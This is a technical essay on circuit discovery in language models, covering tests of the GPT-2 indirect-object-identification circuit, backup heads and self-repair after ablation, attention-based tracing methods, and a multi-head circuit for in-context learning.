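In the minimality test, every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's normal value for some choice of $K$. The duplicate-token head 0.1 had one of the largest effects, raising the circuit's logit difference from 0.60 to 1.90 when the other two heads of its class were removed. The backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 had the smallest, raising it from 0.41 to 0.45 when the name movers and negative heads were removed.

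Because the score is an absolute value, a head can also pass if it makes the circuit perform worse. With the other two name movers removed, the circuit did slightly better without head 9.6 (2.11) than with it (1.91).

The minimality test favours heads inside the circuit over those outside it. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 pass with an effect of only about 0.04, under conditions chosen to reveal it. Wang and colleagues did not look for the most favourable conditions for each of the 118 heads outside the circuit, and some of those heads might well reach 0.04 under such conditions.

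### Statistical tests of the same circuit

None of the three criteria specifies how small a gap has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced them with statistical tests and applied these to six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits that researchers had written into a model by hand. The other four, including the IOI circuit, came from trained transformers. Shi and colleagues define a circuit by its edges and replace missing inputs with values from a similar sentence with different names.

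The IOI circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, while both synthetic circuits passed all three. The first test, equivalence, measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model on a sentence. If the two are equivalent, this should happen about half the time, and Shi and colleagues allowed a range of 40% to 60%. A circuit that scores even very slightly lower than the model on every sentence therefore fails.

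The independence test is the most direct check on heads outside the circuit. Shi and colleagues removed the circuit, ran the rest of the model, and tested whether the remaining model's score on each sentence was statistically independent of the full model's score. The scores should be independent if the circuit does all of the model's computation for the task. For IOI they were not, so the rest of the model retained some information relevant to the task.

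The test doesn't measure how much information remains, and with enough sentences it can detect a very weak relation. Some of the relation might also come from something uninteresting, such as a general preference for certain names that affects both scores.

For their minimality test, Shi and colleagues measured how much the score changes when they remove an edge that does nothing useful. They added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the added edges, and recorded the change, repeating this 10,000 times for IOI. Removing some of the IOI circuit's own edges changed the score no more than removing the added ones did. About 20% of the circuit's edges could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

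This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head matters. Shi and colleagues removed an edge from an otherwise intact circuit, where redundancy can hide the edge's effect. Wang and colleagues first removed other heads to expose the effect of the head they were testing. A head can also matter through its other edges when one edge is unimportant.

The circuit did much better in a more lenient test, where it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Leaving out a random tenth of the model thus usually did more harm than leaving out everything outside the circuit.

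When Shi and colleagues ran knockout tests with substituted names, removing only the IOI circuit moved the output further from normal than removing the complete model did. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage done by a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

### How the backup heads entered the circuit

Wang and colleagues were surprised that knocking out all three name movers, which supply most of the direct push toward the right name, lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

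Repeating path patching on the damaged model showed which heads produced the recovery. Heads that had made only a slight positive difference before were now the main contributors, and some S-inhibition heads also pushed the output directly toward the right name. The negative name movers pushed against that name less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to push toward it.

The eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups behave differently from one another, and the label reflects how the researchers found them more than any function they share. Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble ordinary name movers. Two, 10.2 and 11.9, attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first mention of the subject and favours that name, while 9.7 attends to the second mention and writes negatively.

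Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and could teach the rest to compensate. But Google DeepMind's *The Hydra Effect* found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family trained without dropout.

### How much do later layers restore?

The repair that follows an ablation is the difference between two measures of a head's importance, its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to a logit when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the head and let the later layers recompute.

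In the Chinchilla experiments, which used 1,209 prompts about facts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect for most layers, even though an ablation also disturbs any later computation that relies on the missing output. After attention layer 18 was ablated, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more to the right answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. For ablations in the middle layers, such increases restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

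Those experiments removed the attention heads of a whole layer together. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and used ordinary text instead of prompts for one task. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation deletes a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3.

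Rushing and Nanda found that, for many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model partly repaired the loss when the head was removed. They tested this across a million tokens of text in Pythia-1B and on smaller samples in other model families. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. On some tokens the repair was larger than the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

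Ablating one head at a time can therefore understate each head's contribution. Suppose a head directly adds 0.20 to the logit difference in IOI. If later components restore 70% of the loss, ablating the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.06, just short of a cutoff of 0.07 (2% of 3.56). The researcher leaves the head out even though its direct effect is nearly three times the cutoff.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the most important heads, because importance is so unevenly distributed that these heads stand out even when repair hides a large fraction of their effect. But they warn that borderline heads may end up on the wrong side of the boundary if repair differs between components.

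Path patching avoids part of the problem. In the first round of Wang and colleagues' search, the logits were the receiver, so no other head could compensate. In the later rounds, backup and negative heads after the receiver could respond, which may have hidden some of the weaker heads upstream.

### What does the repairing?

Some of the repair comes from normalisation and involves no head taking over. Let $S$ be the factor by which the model divides the residual stream before the unembedding, and $S'$ its value after an ablation, which is usually smaller. For a head in the last layer of a model with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

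$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit of 15, and removing it changes the ratio $S/S'$ from 1 to only 1.02, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

On the tokens where a head had its largest direct effect, this rescaling restored an average of around 30% of that effect across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Rescaling should have a weaker effect in IOI, where the measure is a difference between two logits. A 2% rescaling adds 0.30 to a logit of 15, but only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56.

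Other repair happens when removing a component also weakens a later component's opposition to it. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and traced much of it to a few neurons in the MLPs. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. These neurons changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens they selected.

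*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition is already present in the undamaged model. In its IOI analysis, all seven heads that its method could reach and that followed its predicted pattern were counterweights. If so, some of what looks like a response to damage is existing opposition that the ablation has left unbalanced.

Opposition can be widespread in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, whereas for unrelated vectors it would be close to 0. The correction also grew or shrank with the previous layer's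 contribution, so weakening one layer would weaken the opposition from the next.

But Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the IOI results. It may matter for finding circuits in newer models, where much of a head's output could disappear one layer later.

An experiment in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) distinguishes a backup response from a weakening of opposition. Researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one after another. As more heads were removed, the backup heads' net response increased. The copy-suppression heads, which oppose tokens that earlier heads have already promoted, had almost stopped doing so by the tenth removal, after weakening steadily.

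The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place and removed only their direct contribution to the input of selected later heads. The backup heads barely responded, or contributed slightly less than before. Whatever triggers them probably depends on a longer route through the model, so a test that cuts only the direct connection between two heads could miss a backup relation between them.

### Looking for redundancy on purpose

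Some search methods are likely to miss parallel routes because of how they work. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classifies connections in a circuit as AND, OR or ADDER gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER sums them. According to the paper's analysis, methods that insert corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) recover AND and ADDER gates in full but only part of an OR gate, or none of it.

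A greedy search removes the first branch of an OR gate because the second still works, then keeps the second because nothing else is left. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete. A method that estimates each branch's effect separately may drop both, since removing either one alone has no effect. Denoising, which inserts clean activations into a corrupted run, finds both branches of an OR gate but has trouble with AND gates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) draws the same contrast in its review of circuit discovery.

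Heads that write into a shared subspace are inputs to an ADDER gate as long as the later head responds in proportion to their total. Once the later head's attention saturates, they act more like inputs to an OR gate. Whether a search finds an outside head can then depend on how strongly the other heads write, even if the outside head's own output stays the same.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for redundancy directly by measuring how much more a head matters after the removal of a primary set of heads, $P$. In the notation used above, the growth in the importance of head $h$ is roughly

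$$\bigl[F(M\setminus P)-F(M\setminus (P\cup\{h\}))\bigr]-\bigl[F(M)-F(M\setminus\{h\})\bigr]$$

For IOI, $P$ was the three name movers, and the other 141 heads were candidates. Single ablations in the intact model ranked a known backup, of which there are eight, above a head that was not a backup 60% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The growth score did so 94% of the time.

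The comparison somewhat favours the method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the eight backups by removing the same three name movers. It is still good evidence that an ordinary one-at-a-time ranking can miss such heads. But a high growth score doesn't prove that a head changed its behaviour, because a head whose output hasn't changed also matters more once the heads that saturated its receiver are gone.

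Some circuits show little redundancy. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies circuits for the distinction between living and non-living things. In each of four models, the researchers took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, deleted its edges, and ran the same search on what was left. The best new circuit had a faithfulness near zero in every model.

They note that a backup mechanism might be spread over many more edges, or might appear only with other data or another measure. Their test is also strict, since it requires a second route from input to output. Removing a complete circuit may delete the signals that a backup head needs. The IOI backups could replace the name movers because the S-inhibition heads were still supplying the signal that marks which name to avoid.

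### Does a head that acts only after damage belong?

The main argument for including such a head is that a circuit should predict what happens when researchers intervene. If someone knew only about the three name movers in GPT-2 small and removed them to disable name copying, the behaviour would be almost unchanged. Completeness requires a good circuit to predict results like this.

Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads copy names even without ablation, on more general text. The heads also began to copy names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that both groups respond to a shared signal, which is consistent with the overlap Yamagiwa and colleagues found between what the S-inhibition head 8.10 writes and what the queries of 10.1 and 10.6 read.

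Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many heads may be able to perform the same task, and that the first to do so may also write a signal that the task is done. Without that head, the residual stream would still indicate that the task is undone, and a later head would respond by performing it. They also give evidence against this as a general explanation, since previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired in the same way.

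The argument for excluding these heads is that a circuit should explain how the intact model produces its output. A head that contributes almost nothing on IOI sentences is not part of that explanation, whatever it can do elsewhere. Ablation can also put the model in a state that no real text would produce, so the model's response may be accidental. The rescaling of the residual stream is clearly accidental, and Rushing and Nanda suspect that other cases of self-repair are by-products too.

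There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding heads. Once the backup heads are in the circuit, researchers testing for completeness must remove them too and see what remains. More heads may then respond, and each head added to the circuit doubles the number of subsets to test.

The choice is easier when researchers measure a head's output before and after the damage. If the head writes the same amount along the relevant direction both times, it was already contributing, and saturation or opposition hid its effect. There is good reason to include such a head in a circuit for the intact model. If it starts writing only after the damage, it would be clearer to list it separately, along with the heads whose removal activates it. Wang and colleagues did not make this distinction within their backup class, because they selected its heads by their effect after the knockout.

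## Which outside heads appear when a signal is traced along its subspace?

Researchers need to know the relevant direction before they can measure how much a head writes along it. Merullo and colleagues chose one or two components by hand for each connection they studied. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, by Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella, describes a way to find the directions automatically for each prompt and follow them back through the model. The method needs only an ordinary run on each prompt and doesn't ablate anything, so later heads have no ablation to compensate for.

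A simpler approach would be to calculate how much an earlier head's full output contributes to a later head's attention score. Franco and Crovella tried this on the name movers 9.9 and 10.0. Many earlier heads scored highly, and the S-inhibition heads known to steer the name movers did not stand out. Most earlier heads write something into the dimensions a given later head reads.

### From an attention score to a list of heads

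Before scaling, the score that a head at position *i* gives to position *j* is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$. Merullo and colleagues applied the singular value decomposition to what earlier heads write. Franco and Crovella apply it to the matrix with which the receiving head compares positions, and this splits the score into 64 terms:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

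Each term pairs a direction on the query side, $u_k$, with a direction on the key side, $v_k$. It is large only if both positions hold something along their half of the pair. (GPT-2's bias terms add a row and a column to the matrix, but the number of terms stays at 64 or fewer.)

Franco and Crovella next discard the terms that cancel out. They treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise, and keep the rest as the set $S$. Suppose there were seven terms: 9, 6, 3, 2, −1, −2 and −2. The last five add up to zero, so $S$ contains 9 and 6, which equal the whole score of 15. The terms 3 and 2 also raise the score, but a head that writes only along their directions will not appear in the trace.

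On real prompts, $S$ usually has 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The S-inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly uses the same six or so, and the previous-token head 4.11 uses mainly one. The duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, which makes sense for a head that checks whether two tokens are identical. Scores were similarly sparse on 256 passages of general text unrelated to IOI.

For every earlier head, Franco and Crovella then estimate how much its output $o$ adds along the directions in $S$, once for what it wrote at position *i* and once for what it wrote at *j*:

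$$c_i=\sum_{k\in S}\sqrt{s_k}\;u_k\cdot o_i \qquad\qquad c_j=\sum_{k\in S}\sqrt{s_k}\;v_k\cdot o_j$$

The square root divides each term's strength equally between the two sides, which is only an approximation. What a head writes along $u_k$ affects the score in proportion to $s_k(v_k\cdot x_j)$, which depends on how much the key side holds along $v_k$. The formula leaves out that amount, so it can rank heads wrongly when the key side holds a lot along one direction and little along another.

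Finally, they keep the smallest set of heads whose contributions add up to at least 70% of the total, and repeat the procedure on each of those heads. They trace further back from a head only if it puts more than half of its attention on a single position, and they ignore attention to the first token, where GPT-2's heads tend to attend when they are otherwise inactive.

The 70% rule can include one head and exclude another that does the same thing. In the invented example from earlier, two named heads write 3.0 and 2.5 along a direction and eight outside heads write 0.3 each. The named heads supply 69.6% of the total, so the rule would add one outside head and leave out the other seven.

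### The IOI trace

Franco and Crovella traced 256 IOI prompts, starting from the three name movers. They drew a graph of the connections that appeared at least 65 times and a sparser "skeleton" of those that appeared more than 170 times.

The skeleton has 21 heads. Because the trace runs backwards from the name movers, it could have reached at most 16 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The skeleton contains 11 of those 16, so its recall is 0.69 (11 of 16) and its precision is 0.52 (11 of 21). These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because the 16 include the three name movers that Franco and Crovella supplied as starting points. If all three are among the 11, the trace found eight of the other 13 known heads, along with ten outside heads.

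Every outside head counts as a mistake when precision is calculated here. But the hand-made circuit did badly in the greedy completeness tests, so some of the ten may be circuit heads that the original search missed.

Heads 2.8 and 4.3 are among the most active outside heads in the traces. Head 2.8 attends to the two-object verb, such as "gave", and feeds both the previous-token head 4.11 and the S-inhibition head 8.6. When Franco and Crovella removed the signals that 2.8 sends, the model's performance on IOI changed, which is some evidence that 2.8 belongs in the circuit. Head 4.3 attends to the preposition at the end of the prompt and to the word before it. The evidence for including 4.3 is weaker because it rests on how often the head appears in the traces.

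Other outside heads appear because the trace covers the name movers' keys, a route that Wang and colleagues did not search. Franco and Crovella found that heads add features to Mary's position very early in the model. Those features help the name movers attend to that position.

Without the projection step, the trace left out most of the heads known to matter and almost everything that heads write at the attended positions. It also contained many spurious-looking connections between early and late layers.

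### Cutting a signal for one reader or for all

To test a connection, Franco and Crovella subtract the part of the sender's output that lies in the traced subspace. They subtract it either from the input of the receiving head alone (a local intervention) or from the sender's output, so that every later component receives the altered stream (a global intervention).

For almost all the connections tested, cutting the connection lowered the logit difference, and boosting it (adding the same signal a second time) raised the logit difference. Local interventions barely changed the vectors. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was generally above 0.999, and the length typically changed by less than 1%.

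If only one head used a signal, cutting it locally or globally would have the same effect. In some cases the global cut had a larger effect, presumably because several paths share the signal. This happened with heads 0.9 and 0.11, which are not in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Cutting all their traced signals globally did considerable damage, and cutting both heads' signals did more than cutting either's alone. Cutting the same signals locally, at the receivers in the graph, did less. Franco and Crovella attribute this to redundant paths in the model. The result would also be consistent with many heads reading the signal, including some the trace left out.

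In other cases the local intervention had a larger effect than the global one. Franco and Crovella suggest that other components modify the signal downstream. Alternatively, the global intervention may also weaken heads that make the right answer less likely. If a name mover and a negative name mover read the same signal, the effects of removing it from both would partly cancel out. Similar results from the two interventions therefore don't prove that only one head reads the signal.

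Franco and Crovella conclude from these differences that signals on different connections have something in common, but they did not compare the signals directly.

### A stricter criterion

The 2024 method uses the score of one position in isolation, so a head that raises every position's score equally can appear in the trace without affecting where the receiver attends.

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the smallest set of components and the smallest subspace such that a head would not have attended to a given position if those components had not written to that subspace. They call this attention-causal communication (ACC), and they state the goal in these terms in their poster for the paper, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*

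Softmax makes this hard to solve exactly, so they replace it with a linear measure called relative attention. With $a_{ij}$ for the score and $n$ for the number of positions the head can look at, it is

$$a_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m\neq j}a_{im}$$

which is the score of position *j* minus the average score of the others. A contribution that is the same for every position now counts for nothing. The method then picks the smallest set of singular directions that accounts for the total relative attention, and the smallest set of components that supplies it.

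ACC also covers cases the 2024 trace skipped. Franco and Crovella found what they call control signals, which make heads attend to a default position known as an attention sink. These signals are at the position the head attends to in GPT-2, and at the position it attends from in Gemma-2 2B.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces a third version, ACC++. ACC chose directions and components separately, so it linked every chosen component to the whole subspace, including directions along which the component wrote very little. In ACC++, each candidate is one component writing along one direction, and most of the resulting signals are one-dimensional.

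ACC++ also uses the real attention weight instead of relative attention. It ranks the candidates by integrated gradients, a standard way of dividing the output of a nonlinear function among its inputs. Let $c_m$ be the amount that a candidate adds to the score of position *m*, and let $p_m(t)$ be the attention on *m* when all scores are multiplied by $t$. The candidate's importance for attention to position *j* is

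$$\mathrm{IG}=\int_0^1 p_j(t)\Bigl(c_j-\sum_m p_m(t)\,c_m\Bigr)\,dt$$

The bracket is zero if the candidate adds the same amount to every position. ACC++ removes candidates in order of importance until the attention falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates become the edges of the circuit. In the IOI prompt comparisons, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight each position would get if attention were uniform, or about 0.16 for a head that can attend to 16 positions.

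ACC++ also builds the graph differently. It starts from components that directly affect the answer's logit, so researchers don't have to specify the name movers in advance. It can include MLPs as senders but doesn't trace what caused their outputs, so it misses any head that influences attention only through an MLP.

### How many components drop out, and why

ACC++ produces much smaller graphs than ACC on the same prompts. The table gives averages per prompt for IOI.

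| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The table probably counts a head once for every pair of tokens it connects. Franco and colleagues describe nodes as model components, but GPT-2 small has only 156 of these (144 heads and 12 MLPs), and the average ACC graph has 205 nodes. Their drawings also label each attention node with a head and the two tokens it connects. If this reading is right, the 85 nodes for GPT-2 small are not 85 different heads, and their number isn't comparable to the 26 heads in the hand-made circuit.

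Franco and colleagues say that their circuits have 50% to 90% fewer components than ACC's. That fits GPT-2 small (59%) and Gemma-2 2B (87%), but in Pythia-160M the number of nodes falls by only 38%. Their circuits agreed with published circuits about as well as ACC's did. Removing the selected signals still changed IOI performance substantially, and much more than removing randomly chosen signals did.

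They also argue that the components ACC++ leaves out are probably spurious, because the head's attention can be broken without removing them. I think this claim is too strong. ACC++ is no doubt right to leave out some of them, such as any that raised every position's score equally. But the procedure stops as soon as the attention is below the threshold, so it can also leave out components that contributed to the attention.

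In the invented example, ACC++ with a threshold of 0.8 would stop after removing the two named heads, which lowers the attention to Mary from 0.981 to 0.769. The circuit would include none of the eight outside heads, although they supply 30% of the signal. With a threshold of 0.6, it would include six of the eight, even though the heads write the same amounts in both cases.

The graph sizes can't show how much of the reduction comes from each cause. One way to find out would be to remove all the omitted components at once and see whether attention or the answer changes.

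### The same heads with different signals

Because ACC++ needs only one run per prompt, Franco and colleagues could trace a separate circuit for each prompt and compare thousands of them. They wrote 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 sentence templates, with either the indirect object first (ABBA, as in "Mary and John … John") or the subject first (BABA). They grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared, counting two signals as the same only if they joined the same components along the same singular direction.

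In GPT-2 small the circuits split cleanly into two groups by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M they grouped by wording instead, and in Gemma-2 2B neither feature explained the groups well. The groups were less distinct when Franco and colleagues compared only which components appeared, so part of the difference lies in what the heads send to each other. (Other researchers have also found that circuits vary with the prompt.)

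Franco and colleagues compared the two groups in GPT-2 small using the most typical circuit from each. In both circuits, head 9.9 moves the indirect object's name to the output, but the signals it receives at the end of the prompt have a negative cosine similarity. They take this as evidence of two mechanisms. In BABA prompts, four heads mark the indirect object as the second item in a pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". In ABBA prompts, the indirect object is the first of the two names, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

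Part of the difference may be a change of sign within a single channel. Swapping the order of the names should reverse the signal in the inhibition channel that Merullo and colleagues found, which alone would produce a negative similarity. But the circuits still separated when the grouping ignored signs, so they also differ in which connections or directions they use.

The descriptions of the signals also need some caution, because language models wrote them. In a larger automated test, one model described each signal from the passages where it was strongest, and a second judged whether the description fitted those passages better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

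Which outside heads appear may also depend on the order of the names. The signals reaching head 3.2 in the typical BABA circuit closely match those reaching head 4.7 in the typical ABBA circuit. Neither head is in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and 4.7 is the Identity Head with the most connections in Yamagiwa and colleagues' diagram. Franco and colleagues suggest that different heads may route similar information in different templates. If so, a cutoff like the skeleton's, which required more than 170 appearances in 256 prompts, would tend to drop a head that matters for only one order.

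Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. On 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, the model used mostly the same heads and MLPs, but the signals grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, with some mixing between Spanish and Portuguese. From a list of heads alone, there would seem to be a single circuit. The average distance between two languages' circuits also rose with the languages' distance in syntax (correlation 0.83) and ancestry (0.88). These correlations rest on only six pairs of languages, and the researchers call them suggestive.

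### Attention and the answer

All three tracing methods select senders by their influence on where a later head attends. The IOI circuit is meant to explain only why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John". A head can strongly influence a later head's attention while barely affecting that prediction.

Head 0.8, which is also outside Wang and colleagues' circuit, probably fits this description. In Franco and colleagues' ABBA circuit, 0.8 and five MLPs mark the indirect object as a proper noun. The final "to" carries a matching signal, and the two signals together increase the attention from 9.9 and 10.0 to the name. But the subject is a proper noun too. If 0.8 marks both names equally, it helps the name movers attend to names without helping them distinguish the right one, and a search based on the logit difference would miss it. In the 2024 study, the signal that 9.9 responds to at the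 attended position cleanly separated names from other words.

When Franco and Crovella locally cut the signals that reach name mover 9.6 at the end of the prompt, its attention score fell as expected, but the logit difference rose, meaning the answer improved. The improvement was larger when the attention score fell further, and boosting the signals made the answer worse. Head 9.6 also slightly harmed the circuit in Wang and colleagues' minimality test.

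Cutting the same signals globally lowered the logit difference, so the heads that send them do help the model overall. They seem to do so through receivers other than 9.6, even though the trace includes them as inputs to 9.6.

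## What if a signal is the sum of many small contributions?

Tracing methods and knockout searches both work best when a few heads send most of a signal. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a behaviour with several steps where a group of heads matters together but no single head matters much.

### A memory built on label tokens

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The task here is to sort short sentences into two classes with meaningless labels. A complaint about a meal might be labeled "bar", and praise for an evening out "foo". The prompt contains six or twelve labeled examples, then a new sentence followed by an arrow, and the model has to supply the label. It can learn which label goes with which class only from the examples.

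Gao and Gao studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using versions trained only to predict text. Most of their figures are for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads each (1,152 in total). They score the model by its margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong label, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). At a margin of 1 nat, the model gives the right label about 2.7 times the probability of the wrong one.

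The model stores each example at the position of its label token, where the residual stream holds both the label's identity and the class of the preceding sentence. Later heads use this like a key-value memory, finding the right example by its class and retrieving its label.

Patching separated the two. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reverses the right answer, and 86% of that effect in Qwen passes through the values that heads in layers 21–29 read at the label tokens. Another experiment kept the labels and replaced one example's sentence with one from the other class. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and the keys at the label tokens in the same layers accounted for 2.35 nats of that drop. Substituting a different sentence from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the keys seem to hold the class and little else that affects the answer.

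The lookup happens at the final arrow. Two heads, 22.10 and 23.26, carry 40% of the effect of the new sentence's class. About ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, attend from the arrow to the label tokens whose class matches, and copy those labels. Sixteen early heads detect whether any label has occurred twice, which helps switch the lookup on. If no label has, the readers put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful.

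### The heads that write the class

A label token starts with no information about the sentence before it, so attention heads have to supply the sentence's class. About twenty heads in layers 10–23, called the writers, attend from the label token to the words of the sentence and add the class to the label token's residual stream. No writer accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and the top twenty together account for 64–92%.

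These figures imply that the twenty heads contribute very evenly, with an average of 3.2–4.6% each. They also leave 8–36% of the effect unaccounted for, some of which probably comes from other heads. It is hard to judge how precise the shares are, because Gao and Gao don't explain what the range covers, and the appendix table of confidence intervals for their other results doesn't include it.

Knocking out six named writers did no more harm than knocking out six random heads from the same layers. But those six supply at most 30% of the effect, and the readers can probably still match the classes using the rest. This test alone is therefore weak grounds for leaving the six out of the circuit.

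For each task, the writers all add to a single direction in the residual stream that encodes the class. The direction is the same whichever label the sentence has, and one dimension is enough to distinguish two classes. This is the summation described earlier, but with about twenty writers instead of a few.

When the senders are in different layers, the sum is only an approximation. Gao and Gao showed this in SmolLM3 by adding a fixed amount of the class direction to the label tokens. They used tasks that the model can't learn from examples without help, and also supplied the class of the new sentence. Adding it all at layer 16 raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while dividing it among four layers raised the margin by 0.56. Doubling the amount reduced the gain from a single layer to 0.20 and increased the gain from four layers to 0.69. They suggest that each layer reads and reshapes what earlier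 layers wrote, so the model handles a large addition less well when it is all made at one layer.

### Why one reader is not enough

The readers are easier to detect as a group. Gao and Gao chose twenty of them using one set of prompts and ablated them together on a new set. The margin fell by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Ablating a single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09.

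In Llama, testing one head at a time would find almost nothing. The researchers ablated each of the 288 heads in layers 16–27 separately. No head changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 of them changed it by 0.03 or less. The researchers then took the 24 heads whose removal had raised the margin the most and ablated them together on new prompts. This raised the margin by 1.90 nats, whereas ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.12. The small individual effects were therefore not just noise, since ranking heads by noise would not have produced a group with a large effect on new prompts.

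A weak signal in each head doesn't explain the need for so many readers, because a single reader's attention already distinguishes the two classes to some extent. Gao and Gao argue that the limit is the size of each head's output. Suppose head $i$ puts a share $m_i$ of its attention on label tokens, and the values there differ by $\Delta v$ between the two labels. Its direct contribution to the margin is then at most

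$$\frac{m_i\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(i)}\,\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

where $w$ is the direction that separates the logits of the two labels and $\rho$ is the scale of the final residual stream. In Qwen, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. A change of 1.3 nats between two prompts needs at least four, because one head can go from +0.2 to −0.2. In practice, 14 heads produced half of such a change and 46 produced 80%.

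The bound shows that one head can't produce the signal alone in this model, but its minimum of seven heads is still far below ninety. It also treats the size of each head's output as fixed, although training could have made some heads' outputs larger.

Amplifying three of the twenty readers did not fully make up for losing the other seventeen, so the seventeen evidently supply information that the three lack, rather than only making the signal larger. Doubling the output of the three raised the margin by 0.40 nats when the labels were rare words such as "zorp" and by 0.25 when they were symbols such as "foo". Ablating the other seventeen lowered the margin by 0.89 and 0.50, and quadrupling the output of the three then reduced these losses only to 0.46 and 0.44. Gao and Gao leave open why training spread the signal across so many readers.

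### From 67 named heads to 189

In their abstract, Gao and Gao write that the named heads alone reproduce the behaviour. To test this, they resample-ablated all the other heads, but only at the final arrow. At every other position, including the label tokens, all 1,152 heads ran normally. The test can therefore show that the named heads are enough to read the memory, but not that the named writers are enough to build it.

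The first version of the circuit had 67 heads. Many unnamed heads in layers 20–27 still mattered as a group, so the researchers ablated each head in those layers separately and added the eight whose removal lowered the margin by more than 0.03 nats. Four of the eight were readers that had narrowly missed the original list. The researchers also added four heads from the early layers, which brought the total to 79. After a later experiment that used ordinary words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, they added 110 more, for a total of 189.

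The table gives Qwen's margin with different sets of heads left running at the arrow. These values were calculated from the intact margins and the reported differences.

| Heads kept at the arrow | Margin, symbol labels | Margin, rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| A random set of similar size | about −0.1 | about 0.2 |
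| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

The 79 heads keep 49% of the margin with symbol labels and 59% with rare words. Gao and Gao report about 60% for both. With mean ablation, the shares are 60% and 77%.

On their own, the 189 heads give more than twice the full model's margin, because the test removes the other heads, many of which reduce it. Together, those other heads lower the margin by 0.89 with symbols and 1.26 with rare words, more than the full model's margins of 0.55 and 1.14. The abstract's claim is fair if it means that the named heads are enough to produce the right answer, but they don't reproduce the size of the model's margin.

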